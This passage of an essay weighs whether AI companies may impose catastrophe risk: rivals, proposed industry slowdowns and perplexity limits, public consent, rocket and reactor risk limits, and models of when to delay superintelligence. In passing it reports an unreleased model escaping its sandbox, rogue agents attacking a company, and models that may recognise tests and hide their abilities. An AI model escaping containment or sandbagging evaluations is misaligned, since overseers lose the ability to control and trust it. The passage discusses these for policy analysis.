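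Yudkowsky and Soares deny that the 2-point benefit exists. They think nobody knows how to build a superintelligence that would not kill everyone, so a careful company's version would be as deadly as a careless one's. On their view, the risk depends on whether anyone builds one, and a company that joins the race mainly brings the date forward. Amodei believes that with the right choices people can make the risks "very small". Their main disagreement is technical, about whether the precautions companies can take would make a superintelligence any less dangerous. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning one counts against Amodei. Researchers may still find a plan, though, and Amodei wants to slow down partly to give them time.

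Employees face a similar calculation. A safety researcher who resigns may make room for someone less worried, which is a reason to stay, and Hubinger stayed. Coxon had less reason to, because he worked on pretraining, which makes models more capable. His resignation also had effects that his work could not have had. Amodei published his essay calling for a slowdown only days after Coxon's post (Murphy, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*), but he gave other reasons for it, so we can't credit Coxon with the essay. Still, anyone who judges a resignation only by who the replacement would be leaves out what the public learns from it.

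Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, went further on October 8 in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. If every safety-minded employee followed his advice, the companies might become less careful, and the 2-point benefit could disappear. They would also lose skilled staff and some of their credibility with recruits and governments, which might slow them down. The advice is good if slowing the companies reduces risk more than making them less careful increases it. It is easier to defend as advice to a whole group than to one person, because a company can replace one researcher far more easily than hundreds.

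### The argument from rivals in the nuclear arms race

Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, compared the AI race to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. According to Axios, he warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks. Many of the project's scientists joined because they feared Germany would get the bomb first.

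Compton reportedly said that Nazi slavery would be better than risking the end of mankind, which limits that argument. Presumably he thought people could recover from even the worst conquest but not from extinction. Amodei's sentence about authoritarian powers does not make this comparison. If a company had to choose between authoritarian rule and a 25 percent chance of extinction, Compton's reasoning would favour authoritarian rule.

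But Compton's remark leaves out that a German bomb could have ignited the atmosphere if an American one could. American restraint would have prevented this only if Germany had failed to build a bomb or had also held back. AI companies can make the same argument about their rivals, and it is the best part of their case. An authoritarian government that carelessly built superintelligence would expose everyone to the risk of extinction as well as to its rule.

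The Manhattan Project also shows that work can continue after a rival drops out. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left in late 1944, after learning that Germany had given up its bomb programme, but nearly all his colleagues stayed. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the Americans tested the first bomb in July. By then they had other reasons, including the war with Japan and the wish to finish years of work. An AI company that started because of its rivals could likewise find new reasons to continue if those rivals stopped.

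McNamara later estimated how the Soviet Union would respond to American defence spending, and a similar estimate of rivals' responses would help in judging AI companies. In his 1965 figures, a Soviet build-up would undo part of the saving in American lives from extra defences. He counted that loss, which corresponds to the 4 points in the made-up example, against the spending. In his 1967 speech on deterrence, he also admitted that the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had had better information about Soviet plans. A company that overestimates its rivals can make the same mistake, and will then create some of the competition it feared.

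### The offers to slow down

If rivals agree to stop, the argument from rivals is no longer a reason for a company to continue. In 2026, for the first time, several leaders who had used the argument said publicly that they wanted the whole field to slow down.

Their employees had acted earlier, in July 2026, when 1,171 people at AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*. The statement says that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and it asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing everyone down together. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, both signed it.

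In his September essay Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been improving much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was that the agents that attacked another company in July had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet. He thought an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger.

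Amodei proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators permanent access like that of an employee. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law made coordination difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. Governments may be slow to do their part. Amodei had complained of this in June in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, where he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello.

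Altman agreed the same day and said OpenAI would admit evaluators too, in a post Reece (2026) quotes in *Pacing the frontier*. He accepted that the change would have a downside, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026). Musk also backed the call.

On November 30 Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed shared limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. A company would have to show enough safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. They wrote that they would rather give up superintelligence than let people lose control of the future. But they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules, as Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people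 AI can get*.

| Date | Proposal or reply | What its author undertook | What remained open |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 12 | Amodei's essay | To give outside evaluators employee-like access to Anthropic | The limits on progress, which need other companies and governments |
| September 12 | Altman's reply | To give evaluators the same access to OpenAI | How much to slow down |
| September 12 | Musk's reply | Support for the idea | How his own company would slow down |
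| November 30 | Altman and Brockman's proposal | Never to build superintelligence at the price of human control | The first limit, the checking and the penalties |
| December 4 | Kaplan's reply | To work on shared measures; he also published Anthropic's figures | Which measures and limits to adopt |

The evaluators are the most concrete item in the table. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf objects that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. He is right that an evaluator without such backing can't make a company stop. But evaluators could tell each company whether its rivals were keeping their promises, which it needs to know before it can safely stop.

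Anthropic later said it would accept evaluators from several organizations. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, it also published figures on the share of its AI research that AI performs, how well it oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. It said it would expect these figures to change if the field coordinated, which means it would behave differently without the race, as the argument from rivals implies.

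### Choosing a number for the limit

Altman and Brockman suggested basing the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 5 means that the model's predictions of the next piece of text are, on average, as uncertain as a pick among five equally likely options. Better models have lower perplexity, so companies would agree not to go below a set value until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

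Pachocki had proposed the measure a week earlier and published OpenAI's own results, which he admitted gave competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Kaplan (2026) responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing Anthropic's curve, but warned that the measure has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns from text, and leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches the model to solve problems and write code. Companies could also manipulate the measure, or stay above the limit and put more effort into reinforcement learning.

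McNamara's ceiling of 1,000 Minuteman missiles had the same weakness, since it did not count warheads. An agreed perplexity would still be a real limit, which no stated probability of catastrophe has been. But nobody knows what perplexity corresponds to a 1 percent or a 25 percent risk of catastrophe.

### What the companies did in the meantime

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra shortly before Altman told staff he was considering a voluntary pause with rival companies, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). Around the same time, the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan because Astra was using so much computing power. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Anthropic released its new Opus model ten days after Amodei's essay, and it released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9. OpenAI's proposal for limits, *People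 must remain in control of the future* (2026), also calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

None of this refutes the argument from rivals, under which a company may continue until the others agree to stop, but the offers don't confirm it either. A company that wanted to race anyway could make the same offers, because they would commit it to nothing until everyone else accepted. The actions companies take alone are more informative.

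OpenAI did slow down alone. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company paused its frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI's November post describes a pause in September "at a real competitive cost", which may be the same pause or another one. The company was still among the leaders in November. This suggests that a leading company can slow down for a while without somebody worse taking its place, though it doesn't show that OpenAI could do so for a year.

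Amodei's view of China supports the same conclusion. As Mowshowitz summarizes it, Amodei thinks that America's lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions and that America has other ways to hold China back. If so, the threat from authoritarian powers may justify staying in the race, but it does not justify developing AI as fast as possible. Karpf adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's share offering. A delay would have cost the company money without helping any foreign government, unless Anthropic needed the money to keep up.

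Not every rival has offered to slow down. Semafor reports that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, argued that superintelligence should not be "restricted to a few institutions" and was surprised that so much of the discussion was about doom. Altman took his staff through three proposals the industry had discussed, and The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted that he would soon find out how hard it is to get every developer to agree.

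A signed promise to stop at a stated level of capability would be a much better test, if it took effect only once named rivals had signed it too. A company that is building AI only because of its rivals would lose nothing by signing, as long as the law allowed it and evaluators could check that the others complied. Altman and Brockman's proposal is roughly like this, but it doesn't state a level of capability. If all the rivals did sign, Amodei could still say that stopping deprives humanity of AI's benefits. He would then have to say whether those benefits are worth a 25 percent risk, which he has so far been able to avoid because he has rivals.

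## Checking who agreed to the risk

Passengers who learn that a plane has a 25 percent chance of crashing can refuse to board, but nobody can opt out of an AI catastrophe. Even if a company is right that the benefits justify the risk and that it makes the risk smaller, it still imposes that risk on people who never agreed to it.

In 1969 Chauncey Starr, an American engineer, tried to measure how much choice matters. He concluded that the public accepts voluntary risks "roughly 1000 times greater" than involuntary ones. If this held for AI, and AI researchers were willing to run a 10 percent risk of dying from their own work, the most they could expect the public to accept would be

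10 percent ÷ 1,000 = 0.01 percent, or 1 in 10,000

### Where the factor of 1,000 came from

In *Revealed Preferences*, Otway and Cohen (1975) describe and test Starr's method of inferring which risks people accept from the risks they had already tolerated. Starr used national accident records to find the risk of death in various activities, estimated each activity's benefit in dollars, and plotted risk against benefit. Voluntary activities seemed to lie along one curve and involuntary ones along another, with about a thousand times less risk for the same benefit. On both curves the risk appeared to rise with the cube of the benefit, so people would accept eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

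Otway and Cohen fitted new curves to the same data and could not reproduce this pattern. Starr's involuntary curve had only four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Natural hazards bring no benefit, so he had placed them arbitrarily on the benefit scale. Without that point, involuntary risk rose with about the sixth power of the benefit, compared with a power of 1.8 for voluntary activities. Curves with such different slopes cross, so the ratio between them depends on the level of benefit. Otway and Cohen called any numerical ratio drawn from these data speculative, though they agreed that people care about being able to avoid or control a risk.

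The estimates of benefit were just as fragile. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per person per year by estimating how much smaller the economy might be without it. Otway and Cohen showed that using the industry's own output instead gave a value of only about $100. Under Starr's cube rule, a benefit one-tenth as large justifies only one-thousandth of the risk. At the lower value, the risk from electricity would therefore be about 1,000 times above the curve for involuntary risks, roughly where Starr put the risks people choose.

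Starr also assumed that people accept the risks they live with. In 1978 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues tested this by asking members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon, and their husbands, about 30 activities and technologies. For each one, people could call the present risk acceptable, or say how many times safer it would have to be or how many times riskier it could be. They wanted more safety in half the answers and called the risk acceptable in 40 percent. Accident records can't show this dissatisfaction, because objecting to a risk doesn't change a person's chance of dying from it.

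Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study online with 75 Americans. This time people called the present risk acceptable in 66 percent of their answers and wanted more safety in 26 percent. Many of the activities had become safer since 1978, and the new group was more varied, so the change does not show that people had become more tolerant of danger.

The new answers don't fit Starr's rule either. People rated nuclear power the least voluntary and most dreaded of the 30 risks, and on average wanted it about two and a half times safer. But they wanted skiing, which is almost entirely voluntary, to be 7 to 12 times safer. These averages are rough because only 75 people answered, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that people mostly want protection from risks they did not choose.

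People also rated the risks they could choose as the ones they could control by skill or care. An AI catastrophe would be involuntary, uncontrollable for nearly everyone, new, poorly understood and possibly fatal to all. We expect people to demand much more safety from AI than from a risk they choose, but the research does not establish whether they would want AI to be 10 times safer or 10,000 times safer.

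### What regulators allow

Governments have had to choose numbers anyway. A company may launch a rocket from the United States only if the danger to the public is within the limits set by *§ 450.101 Safety criteria* in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has safety goals for reactors, and its *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* recounts their history.

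| Activity | Who or what is at risk | Highest risk |
|---|---|---|
| Rocket launch | Any one member of the public | 1 in a million chance of becoming a casualty, per launch |
| Rocket launch | The whole public together | 1 expected casualty in 10,000 launches |
| Rocket launch | Any one worker at a neighbouring operation | 1 in 100,000 chance of becoming a casualty, per launch |
| Nuclear reactor | An average person within a mile | 0.1 percent of the risk of sudden death from all other accidents |
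| Nuclear reactor | People within 10 miles | 0.1 percent of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes |
| Nuclear reactor | The reactor core | 1 in 10,000 chance of damage per year |

The rule allows workers at neighbouring launch sites to face ten times the individual risk allowed for other people. These workers have at least chosen to work near rockets, so the rule makes some allowance for choice, but far less than Starr's factor of 1,000.

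An American's chance of dying in an accident is very roughly 1 in 2,000 a year. The goal for people living next to a reactor is a thousandth of that, or 1 in 2 million. Hubinger's estimate for AI, about 1.05 percent a year, is about 21,000 times the reactor goal, and it applies to everyone on Earth.

The launch rule shows why a limit for each person is not enough when everyone could die together. Take Häggström's AI model with a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people. For each person, the risk would just meet the individual limit for a rocket. But the expected number of deaths is 8,000, which is 80 million times the limit for the public as a whole. To meet that limit, the chance of extinction would have to be no more than

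0.0001 ÷ 8,000,000,000, or about 1 in 80 trillion

Nobody could demonstrate such a small probability. Regulators did not write the rule with extinction in mind, but they recognised that a low probability may not be enough if a failure could be very destructive. A launch company must also either be able to abort the flight, show that any foreseeable failure would do little harm, or satisfy the government that the rocket has proved reliable. An AI company could not promise that losing control of a superintelligence would do little harm. Under a similar rule, it would need a dependable way to stop the system or a long safety record, and nobody can have one with the first superintelligence.

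### What makes a number a limit

The launch figures are true limits. The government fixed them before a company planned its flight, and the company can't change them. If the risk is too high, the rocket can't launch. If flight data show that the rocket has crossed a safety boundary, an abort system must end the flight.

The reactor figures look similar but are much less binding. The NRC decided in 1990 that its risk calculations were too uncertain to serve as requirements for individual plants. It uses its safety goals to judge whether its detailed rules on design and operation, which plants must obey, are strict enough. It later told its staff to write into the policy that safety goals are "goals" and not limits. In 1980 its advisory committee had proposed a stricter system with two numbers for each danger, a goal and a higher figure that no plant could exceed.

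The committee also took benefits into account. It estimated that pollution from a coal plant would kill between 10 and 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity. For a nuclear plant producing the same amount, it proposed a maximum of 10 delayed cancer deaths and a goal of fewer than two. A regulator can therefore allow for the harm of going without a technology, as Bostrom wants, and still set a maximum.

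| Number | Who set it | What happens if the risk is higher |
|---|---|---|
| Launch limits | The government, for private companies | The rocket may not fly |
| Reactor safety goals | The government, for private companies | Regulators can tighten their rules |
| 1968 standard for nuclear weapons | The Defense Department, for its own weapons | Older weapons stayed in service |
| Compton's reported three in a million | The scientist in charge | He would have stopped the project, if the story is true |
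| Amodei's 25 percent | Amodei, as an estimate | Nothing, because he named no maximum |

An AI company that chose its own acceptable probability of catastrophe could excuse itself as the military did, and competition would give it a strong reason to do so.

Regulators also accepted the risk of reactors before they had any number for it. Until 1975, no method existed for calculating the overall risk of the American type of reactor. For years, officials licensed plants on the judgment that they posed "no undue risk", without calculating how much risk remained. They began developing numerical safety goals only after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. The Commission's own safety advisory committee recommended such goals that May, and two official inquiries asked the Commission to explain its approach to safety more clearly.

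### Who accepted the nuclear risk

American policy defined sufficient force as the ability to kill a fifth or a quarter of the Soviet population, and Soviet civilians had no say in it. Nobody asked the people of Western Europe either, although the Pentagon estimated in 1962 that a Soviet first strike would kill 115 million of them. They could vote for governments allied with the United States, but not for the American president who would decide whether to fire.

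Enthoven and Smith claimed only that the American side had consented. They wrote that the president, Congress and, "apparently", the general public had accepted the Secretary of Defense's judgment. This claim has some basis, since Congress voted on the budget every year, McNamara explained the policy in a public speech in 1967, and Americans who disliked it could vote against the people responsible.

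But a public that doesn't protest may not know what it is accepting. McNamara's calculations were in secret memoranda. The military's work on accidental explosions was also secret, and officials assured the public that such an explosion was essentially impossible. Americans may also have approved of threatening the Soviet Union without accepting the risk to themselves if the threat failed, which the damage criterion did not measure. The AI leaders have been more open about the risk, since anyone can read Amodei's figure and object to it.

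They have less authority to act on it, however. Voters didn't elect Amodei or Altman and can't remove them. Governments could stop the companies and mostly haven't. One could call this acceptance, but that would have the same weakness as "apparently", because a legislature that hasn't acted may be divided, badly informed or slow. Using a chatbot isn't agreement either, because someone who gives it up still faces the same risk of extinction.

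Anthropic's investors come closest to having given informed consent. They received 93 pages of risks before the company sold its shares and could decline to buy, but declining would protect only their money. Coxon was in a similar position when he resigned, because leaving the company did not protect him from the danger he was warning about.

### One operation for every patient

Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to a risky heart bypass. Whether a patient should have the surgery depends, among other things, on how he feels about risk, how much he values later years over earlier ones, and whether a better surgeon may soon be available. Those are good reasons for letting the patient decide. But superintelligence would be a single operation on 8 billion patients, who would answer these questions differently.

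Bostrom's simplest model shows who would disagree. Suppose again that superintelligence adds 20 years to everyone's life and carries a 25 percent risk of killing everyone. A person with *L* years left gains if

0.75 × (*L* + 20) > *L*, which means *L* < 60

Most adults have less than 60 years left, so a vote based purely on self-interest would probably pass. Most of the losers would be children and teenagers, few of whom could vote.

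If superintelligence offered 1,400 years of life, everyone would gain in this model, even at a 25 percent risk. But companies should then find it easy to get people to agree, which makes it harder to justify not asking them.

A supporter of an early launch could object that asking people takes time. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, although superintelligence would not have saved all of them. Doctors also operate without consent on unconscious patients who would die if they waited. But humanity can be asked, and in Bostrom's own models, waiting is often the best choice. When the initial risk is high, the best delay is typically several years, which researchers would use to make the system safer. People could decide during that time whether to accept the risk, so asking them would cause no extra deaths.

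A better reply is that refusal also affects people who did not agree to it. If most people vote against superintelligence, a dying woman who would gladly take the risk loses a chance of a cure. Her loss is real, but it differs from that of someone killed by an AI, because nobody gave her the disease, whereas a company would have built the AI. This won't convince people who see no moral difference between causing a death and failing to prevent one, so for them the case for consent is weaker.

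In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom "says not a word about consent" and thinks this suggests an elitist attitude. The charge is a little unfair, because Bostrom was calculating what would benefit people, not recommending a policy. But the surgery comparison does leave out consent, since a surgeon must not operate on a patient who refuses, even when certain that the operation would help.

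### A veto or a vote

Häggström does not think medical consent can simply be extended to everyone. In his 2025 paper, he takes up a dilemma from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. If everyone affected by a project must agree to it, each person has a veto, and hardly any large project could go ahead. Under any weaker rule, some people would be exposed to the project against their will. Hansson thinks such a rule should not be called informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

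Someone always objects to a new railway or power station, so Häggström thinks the veto would have halted technological progress. He therefore proposes collective consent through democratic elections in which AI risk is central to the campaigns and voters understand it. In 2025, he wrote, "we have none of this". He would require such consent even if AI were sure not to kill anyone, because success would still upend the labour market and change every part of society.

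In *Full speed ahead!* he goes further and asks for the agreement of "a solid majority of the world's population". This is a reasonable standard for a worldwide risk, but no institution could apply it. Most of the leading companies are in the United States, and an American election fought entirely over superintelligence would leave out about 96 percent of the world's people. Agreement among many governments would be the nearest substitute, but some of those governments don't represent their own people.

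A majority can also impose a terrible risk on a minority, as in the example of the children. We usually accept majority decisions partly because the losers can try again at the next election, and extinction would make that impossible. This is a reason to require more than a bare majority, though it doesn't determine how much more.

Voters would also need to know how much risk they were agreeing to. Someone who accepts a 1 percent chance of extinction has not accepted 25 percent, and experts' estimates run from almost zero to near certainty. A vote to "build superintelligence safely" would leave the most important question, how much risk to accept, to the companies. Voters could instead approve a maximum risk, which would help them refuse anything riskier, and have an independent body decide whether a system meets it. People already consent to rocket launches in roughly this way, through a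 government that sets the limits rather than by voting on each flight.

Häggström grants that paternalism is sometimes justified, but not when giving people longer lives means risking a high chance of killing them all. In his view, experts shouldn't make that decision for everyone, even if most people are confused about what is good for them.

### What people say when asked

Polls are a poor substitute for a vote, but they are some evidence of whether the public has accepted the risk. In a YouGov poll of British adults in January 2025, commissioned by the campaign group ControlAI, 60 percent supported a ban on developing AI smarter than humans. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against uncontrolled AI development, surveyed 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025. Sixty-four percent thought companies should not develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or should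 never develop it. Only 5 percent supported fast, unregulated development.

Both polls came from groups that want restrictions, and answers about an unfamiliar technology can depend heavily on the wording. Britain and the United States together have only about 5 percent of the world's population. Even so, a 64 to 5 result does not show public acceptance, and only an extremely biased poll could have produced it if the public were willing to accept the risk.

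The institute published its results alongside a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. The requirement for public buy-in is close to what Häggström proposes. It would apply even if the scientists were satisfied, so a company could not meet it just by lowering its estimate of the risk.

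These results don't measure what probability of catastrophe people would tolerate. People who say "proven safe" may mean no risk at all, or they may be content with the standards for aircraft or medicines. Fischhoff's question would be more useful. Pollsters could tell people that some AI leaders put the risk at 10 to 25 percent, and ask how many times safer the technology would have to be. Those who answered "a thousand times" would be accepting a risk of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 4,000, and pollsters could then ask whether they meant that.

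### Whether anyone has set a maximum for AI

No major AI company or law appears to have set an acceptable probability of catastrophe. The companies' safety frameworks instead describe the abilities that would make a model dangerous and the precautions the companies will take once a model has them.

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, is typical. As Häggström describes it, the company tested models in four areas: hacking, helping to make weapons of mass destruction, persuading people, and acting autonomously. It rated the risk in each as low, medium, high or critical, and the model's overall rating was the highest of the four. OpenAI's own rules then determined whether it could release the model. The ratings measure what a model can do, so a "high" rating does not correspond to any particular chance of disaster.

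Such thresholds are like limits in some ways, because the company writes them in advance and promises to act on them. But the company also chooses them, runs the tests and can rewrite the rules.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further. Companies that sign it must decide in advance which large-scale risks they consider acceptable, and must not proceed with a model that fails those criteria. However, signing is voluntary, and each company writes its own criteria, which must include levels of capability and may include estimates of risk. The code sets no maximum probability. California's 2025 law on frontier AI defines a catastrophic risk partly by its size, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries from a single incident. It requires large developers to publish how they assess such risks, but it also sets no maximum probability.

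The companies' proposals of late 2026 did not fill this gap, because Altman and Brockman left the first limit blank and perplexity measures how capable a model is, not how dangerous it is.

There are respectable reasons for avoiding a number. Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung recommend in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024) that companies define acceptable levels of risk but use them mainly to help choose capability thresholds, because estimates of AI risk are not yet reliable enough to decide each case. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission did nearly the same for reactors, using a probability to guide more concrete rules for each plant. But the Commission published its probability, so outsiders can ask whether the rules are strict enough to meet it. With AI, outsiders can see the capability thresholds but not the level of risk they are meant to achieve.

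Häggström doubts that the tests could support such a number. No set of tests can cover every situation a model will meet, and people kept finding new abilities in GPT-4 for months after its release. A capable model may also recognise a test and hide what it can do. The tests then work only if the model is not deceiving its testers, which is one of the things the testers need to find out. OpenAI concluded in its report on GPT-4 that the model was "probably not yet capable of" copying itself and gathering resources on its own. It called for further research but released the model anyway.

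The government won't let a company launch a rocket without a risk analysis that is consistent with past accidents and tests, or more cautious. An AI company that can't estimate the chance of catastrophe can still release its model if the model meets thresholds the company wrote itself.

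## Checking which outcomes can be undone

A decision can be easy to reverse even if its worst outcome is permanent. McNamara bought 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and the United States now keeps about 400. Later governments could shrink or scrap the force as long as deterrence held, but they could not have undone a nuclear war. Similarly, a company whose thresholds turn out to be too loose can withdraw its model, unless the harm has left no one able to do so.

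Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) distinguishes state hazard, the danger of each month spent in a risky situation, from step hazard, the danger of moving to a more powerful system. Nuclear deterrence carries mostly state hazard. At Hellman's rate of 1 percent a year, the chance of war over fifty years is about 40 percent, but governments that disarmed after ten years would have run a risk of only about 10 percent. With superintelligence, much of the danger would lie in the step itself, so trying to reverse it a month later might not help.

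Jones's growth model treats AI more like the missiles because it assumes people can shut AI down, as Houlden explains in a summary also called *The AI Dilemma*. In one of Jones's cases, shutting it down keeps the total risk to 4 percent. If people couldn't do that, the same yearly risk would add up to 63 percent over a century.

### Where AI development stops being reversible

| Step | Can people undo it? |
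|---|---|
| Starting a training run | Yes, by stopping it |
| Releasing a product that runs on the company's computers | Mostly, but not what customers have already done with it |
| Publishing a model's weights | No, once others have copied them |
| An AI system escaping its test environment | Only if people can find and stop every copy |
| Lasting loss of control | No |
| Extinction | No |

A trained model is made up of numbers called weights, and anyone who has them can run the model without the company's permission. Publishing the weights is an ordinary business decision that is usually far less harmful than the disasters at the bottom of the table, but just as permanent. Waiting until release to decide whether to stop may also be too late, since the OpenAI model that escaped its sandbox in August 2026 was unreleased.

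Bostrom concedes that there may be no single moment at which anyone launches superintelligence, only a series of improvements and new uses. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, finds no clear points of no return either. Nobody knows before training a system what it will be able to do, or how many AI chips can spread around the world before governments can no longer control their use, so people may discover a point of no return only after passing it.

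Amodei is more confident, and said on a podcast that if a company had AI equal to a "country of geniuses" in a data centre, "we would know it". Häggström replies that a misaligned system might hide its abilities, as it might during a test. Amodei is probably right about a system that shows its abilities, because its work would be hard to miss, but people most need to recognize a system that hides them.

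People could also lose control slowly. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes a "reversibility threshold", beyond which institutions that have handed their work to AI can't rebuild the lost human expertise by normal means. In the mathematical model of *The enrichment paradox* (2026), a society that delegates a skill for a decade needs centuries of practice to recover it. The model assumes that people learn in proportion to the skill they still have, so a society with almost none learns almost nothing. Real societies can also learn from books and recordings, so centuries is probably an exaggeration. It's still believable that a skill takes longer to recover than to lose, and a society would get no warning when it passed the threshold.

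### The value of waiting

Uncertainty about a step that can't be undone is normally a reason to wait. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan notes that the standard theory of investment under uncertainty predicts delay, yet the United States and China are speeding up while acknowledging that AI could cause a global catastrophe. Tan explains this as a race in which each country fears that the other will move first.

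Waiting also has a cost, because about 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom's timing model weighs those deaths against the safety that researchers gain during a delay. Suppose that launching superintelligence today carries a 25 percent risk of killing everyone, that research cuts this risk by a tenth each year, and that 2.5 percent of people die each year in the meantime. If *p* is the current risk, another year's delay improves a person's chance of surviving the launch by 10 percent of *p*. It also carries a 2.5 percent chance of dying first, which matters only if the launch would have succeeded. The two balance when

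0.10 × *p* = 0.025 × (1 − *p*), which gives *p* = 0.025 ÷ 0.125 = 20 percent

Waiting pays until the risk has fallen to 20 percent, which takes a little over two years.

| Wait | Risk at launch | Chance that a person alive today lives to the launch and survives it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25 percent | 75.0 percent |
| 1 year | 22.5 percent | 75.6 percent |
| 2 years | 20.3 percent | 75.8 percent |
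| 3 years | 18.2 percent | 75.8 percent |
| 5 years | 14.8 percent | 75.1 percent |
| 10 years | 8.7 percent | 70.9 percent |

Choosing the best launch date hardly matters to the individual, whose chance is the same whether the launch happens today or in five years. Waiting those five years, however, lowers the risk of extinction by ten percentage points.

The formula in Bostrom's appendix gives a similar answer:

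*t* = (1 ÷ *r*) × ln[*p*₀ × (*m*₀ + *r*) ÷ (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

Here *p*₀ is the risk today, and *r* is the rate at which it falls, which is 0.105 when the risk drops by 10 percent a year. The death rate is *m*₀ = 0.025 before a successful launch and *m*₁ = 1/1,400 after it. The formula gives a wait of 2.8 years, by which time the risk has fallen to 18.6 percent. This wait is slightly longer than the simple answer, partly because the formula also counts the years people live while they wait.

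The death rate affects the result more than either refinement. Bostrom gets 2.5 percent by dividing one by the 40 years that the average person has left. But only about 0.75 percent of the world's population dies each year, because most people alive today are decades from dying, and this is the better figure for a short delay. With it, the simple rule gives a cut-off of 7 percent (0.0075 ÷ 0.1075), which the risk would take about 12 years to reach. The best wait would be somewhat shorter, since people would age during the delay and die at a higher rate, but it would still be much longer than 2.8 years. The daily death toll that makes delay sound so harmful therefore supports a longer delay than the model recommends.

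### Slower research and future generations

With the original death rate of 2.5 percent and a starting risk of 25 percent, Bostrom's formula gives these results for different rates of safety progress:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | None | 25 percent |
| 10 percent | 2.8 years | 18.6 percent |
| 20 percent | 4.2 years | 9.8 percent |
| 50 percent | 2.9 years | 3.4 percent |
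| 90 percent | 1.4 years | 1.0 percent |

In the model, if safety progress is slower than about 7 percent a year, the best choice is to launch at once and accept a one-in-four chance of extinction. This makes sense only if all that matters is how long present people live, since they would die waiting for a safer launch.

Binder's earlier model counts only whether humanity survives to reach a good future. The same rule applies, but the cost of waiting is the chance of extinction from other causes, which is much smaller than the death rate. If it is 0.1 percent a year and safety research cuts the launch risk by 10 percent a year, the cut-off is

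0.001 ÷ 0.101 ≈ 1 percent

Reaching the cut-off from a risk of 25 percent takes about 31 years. If the risk falls by only 5 percent a year, the cut-off rises to 2 percent and the wait grows to about 50 years. Slow research therefore favors launching immediately in Bostrom's model but waiting much longer in Binder's.

Binder concluded from this gap that a new safety technique can increase the danger to humanity if it makes the risk low enough for people who care mainly about their own survival to accept. Under the simple rule, a technique that cut the risk from 25 to 15 percent would remove a selfish developer's reason to wait, even though humanity's cut-off was still 1 percent.

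Most people care about future generations to some degree, and a reader of Bostrom's paper on LessWrong calculated how much longer a modest degree of concern would justify waiting. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, people who care only about themselves should wait 8 months, and their life expectancy is 1,120 years. People willing to give up a tenth of that life expectancy for future generations should wait 11 years. In the worked example, the same sacrifice would extend the wait from 2.8 years to about 13 and reduce the risk at launch to 6.4 percent.

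### When a pause goes wrong

All these results assume that researchers use the delay well. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways they might be unable to. A pause could come too early and discredit later ones, drive the work into secret or military programmes, let computing power pile up so that progress is explosive once the pause ends, or become permanent.

Suppose the annual death rate is 2.5 percent and a person has a 75 percent chance of surviving without a pause. A two-year pause would raise that chance to 75.8 percent if it worked and lower it to 71.3 percent if it made nothing safer. Somebody who cares only about their own survival should therefore be at least 82 percent sure that the pause will work before supporting it. At today's death rate of 0.75 percent, 24 percent would be enough.

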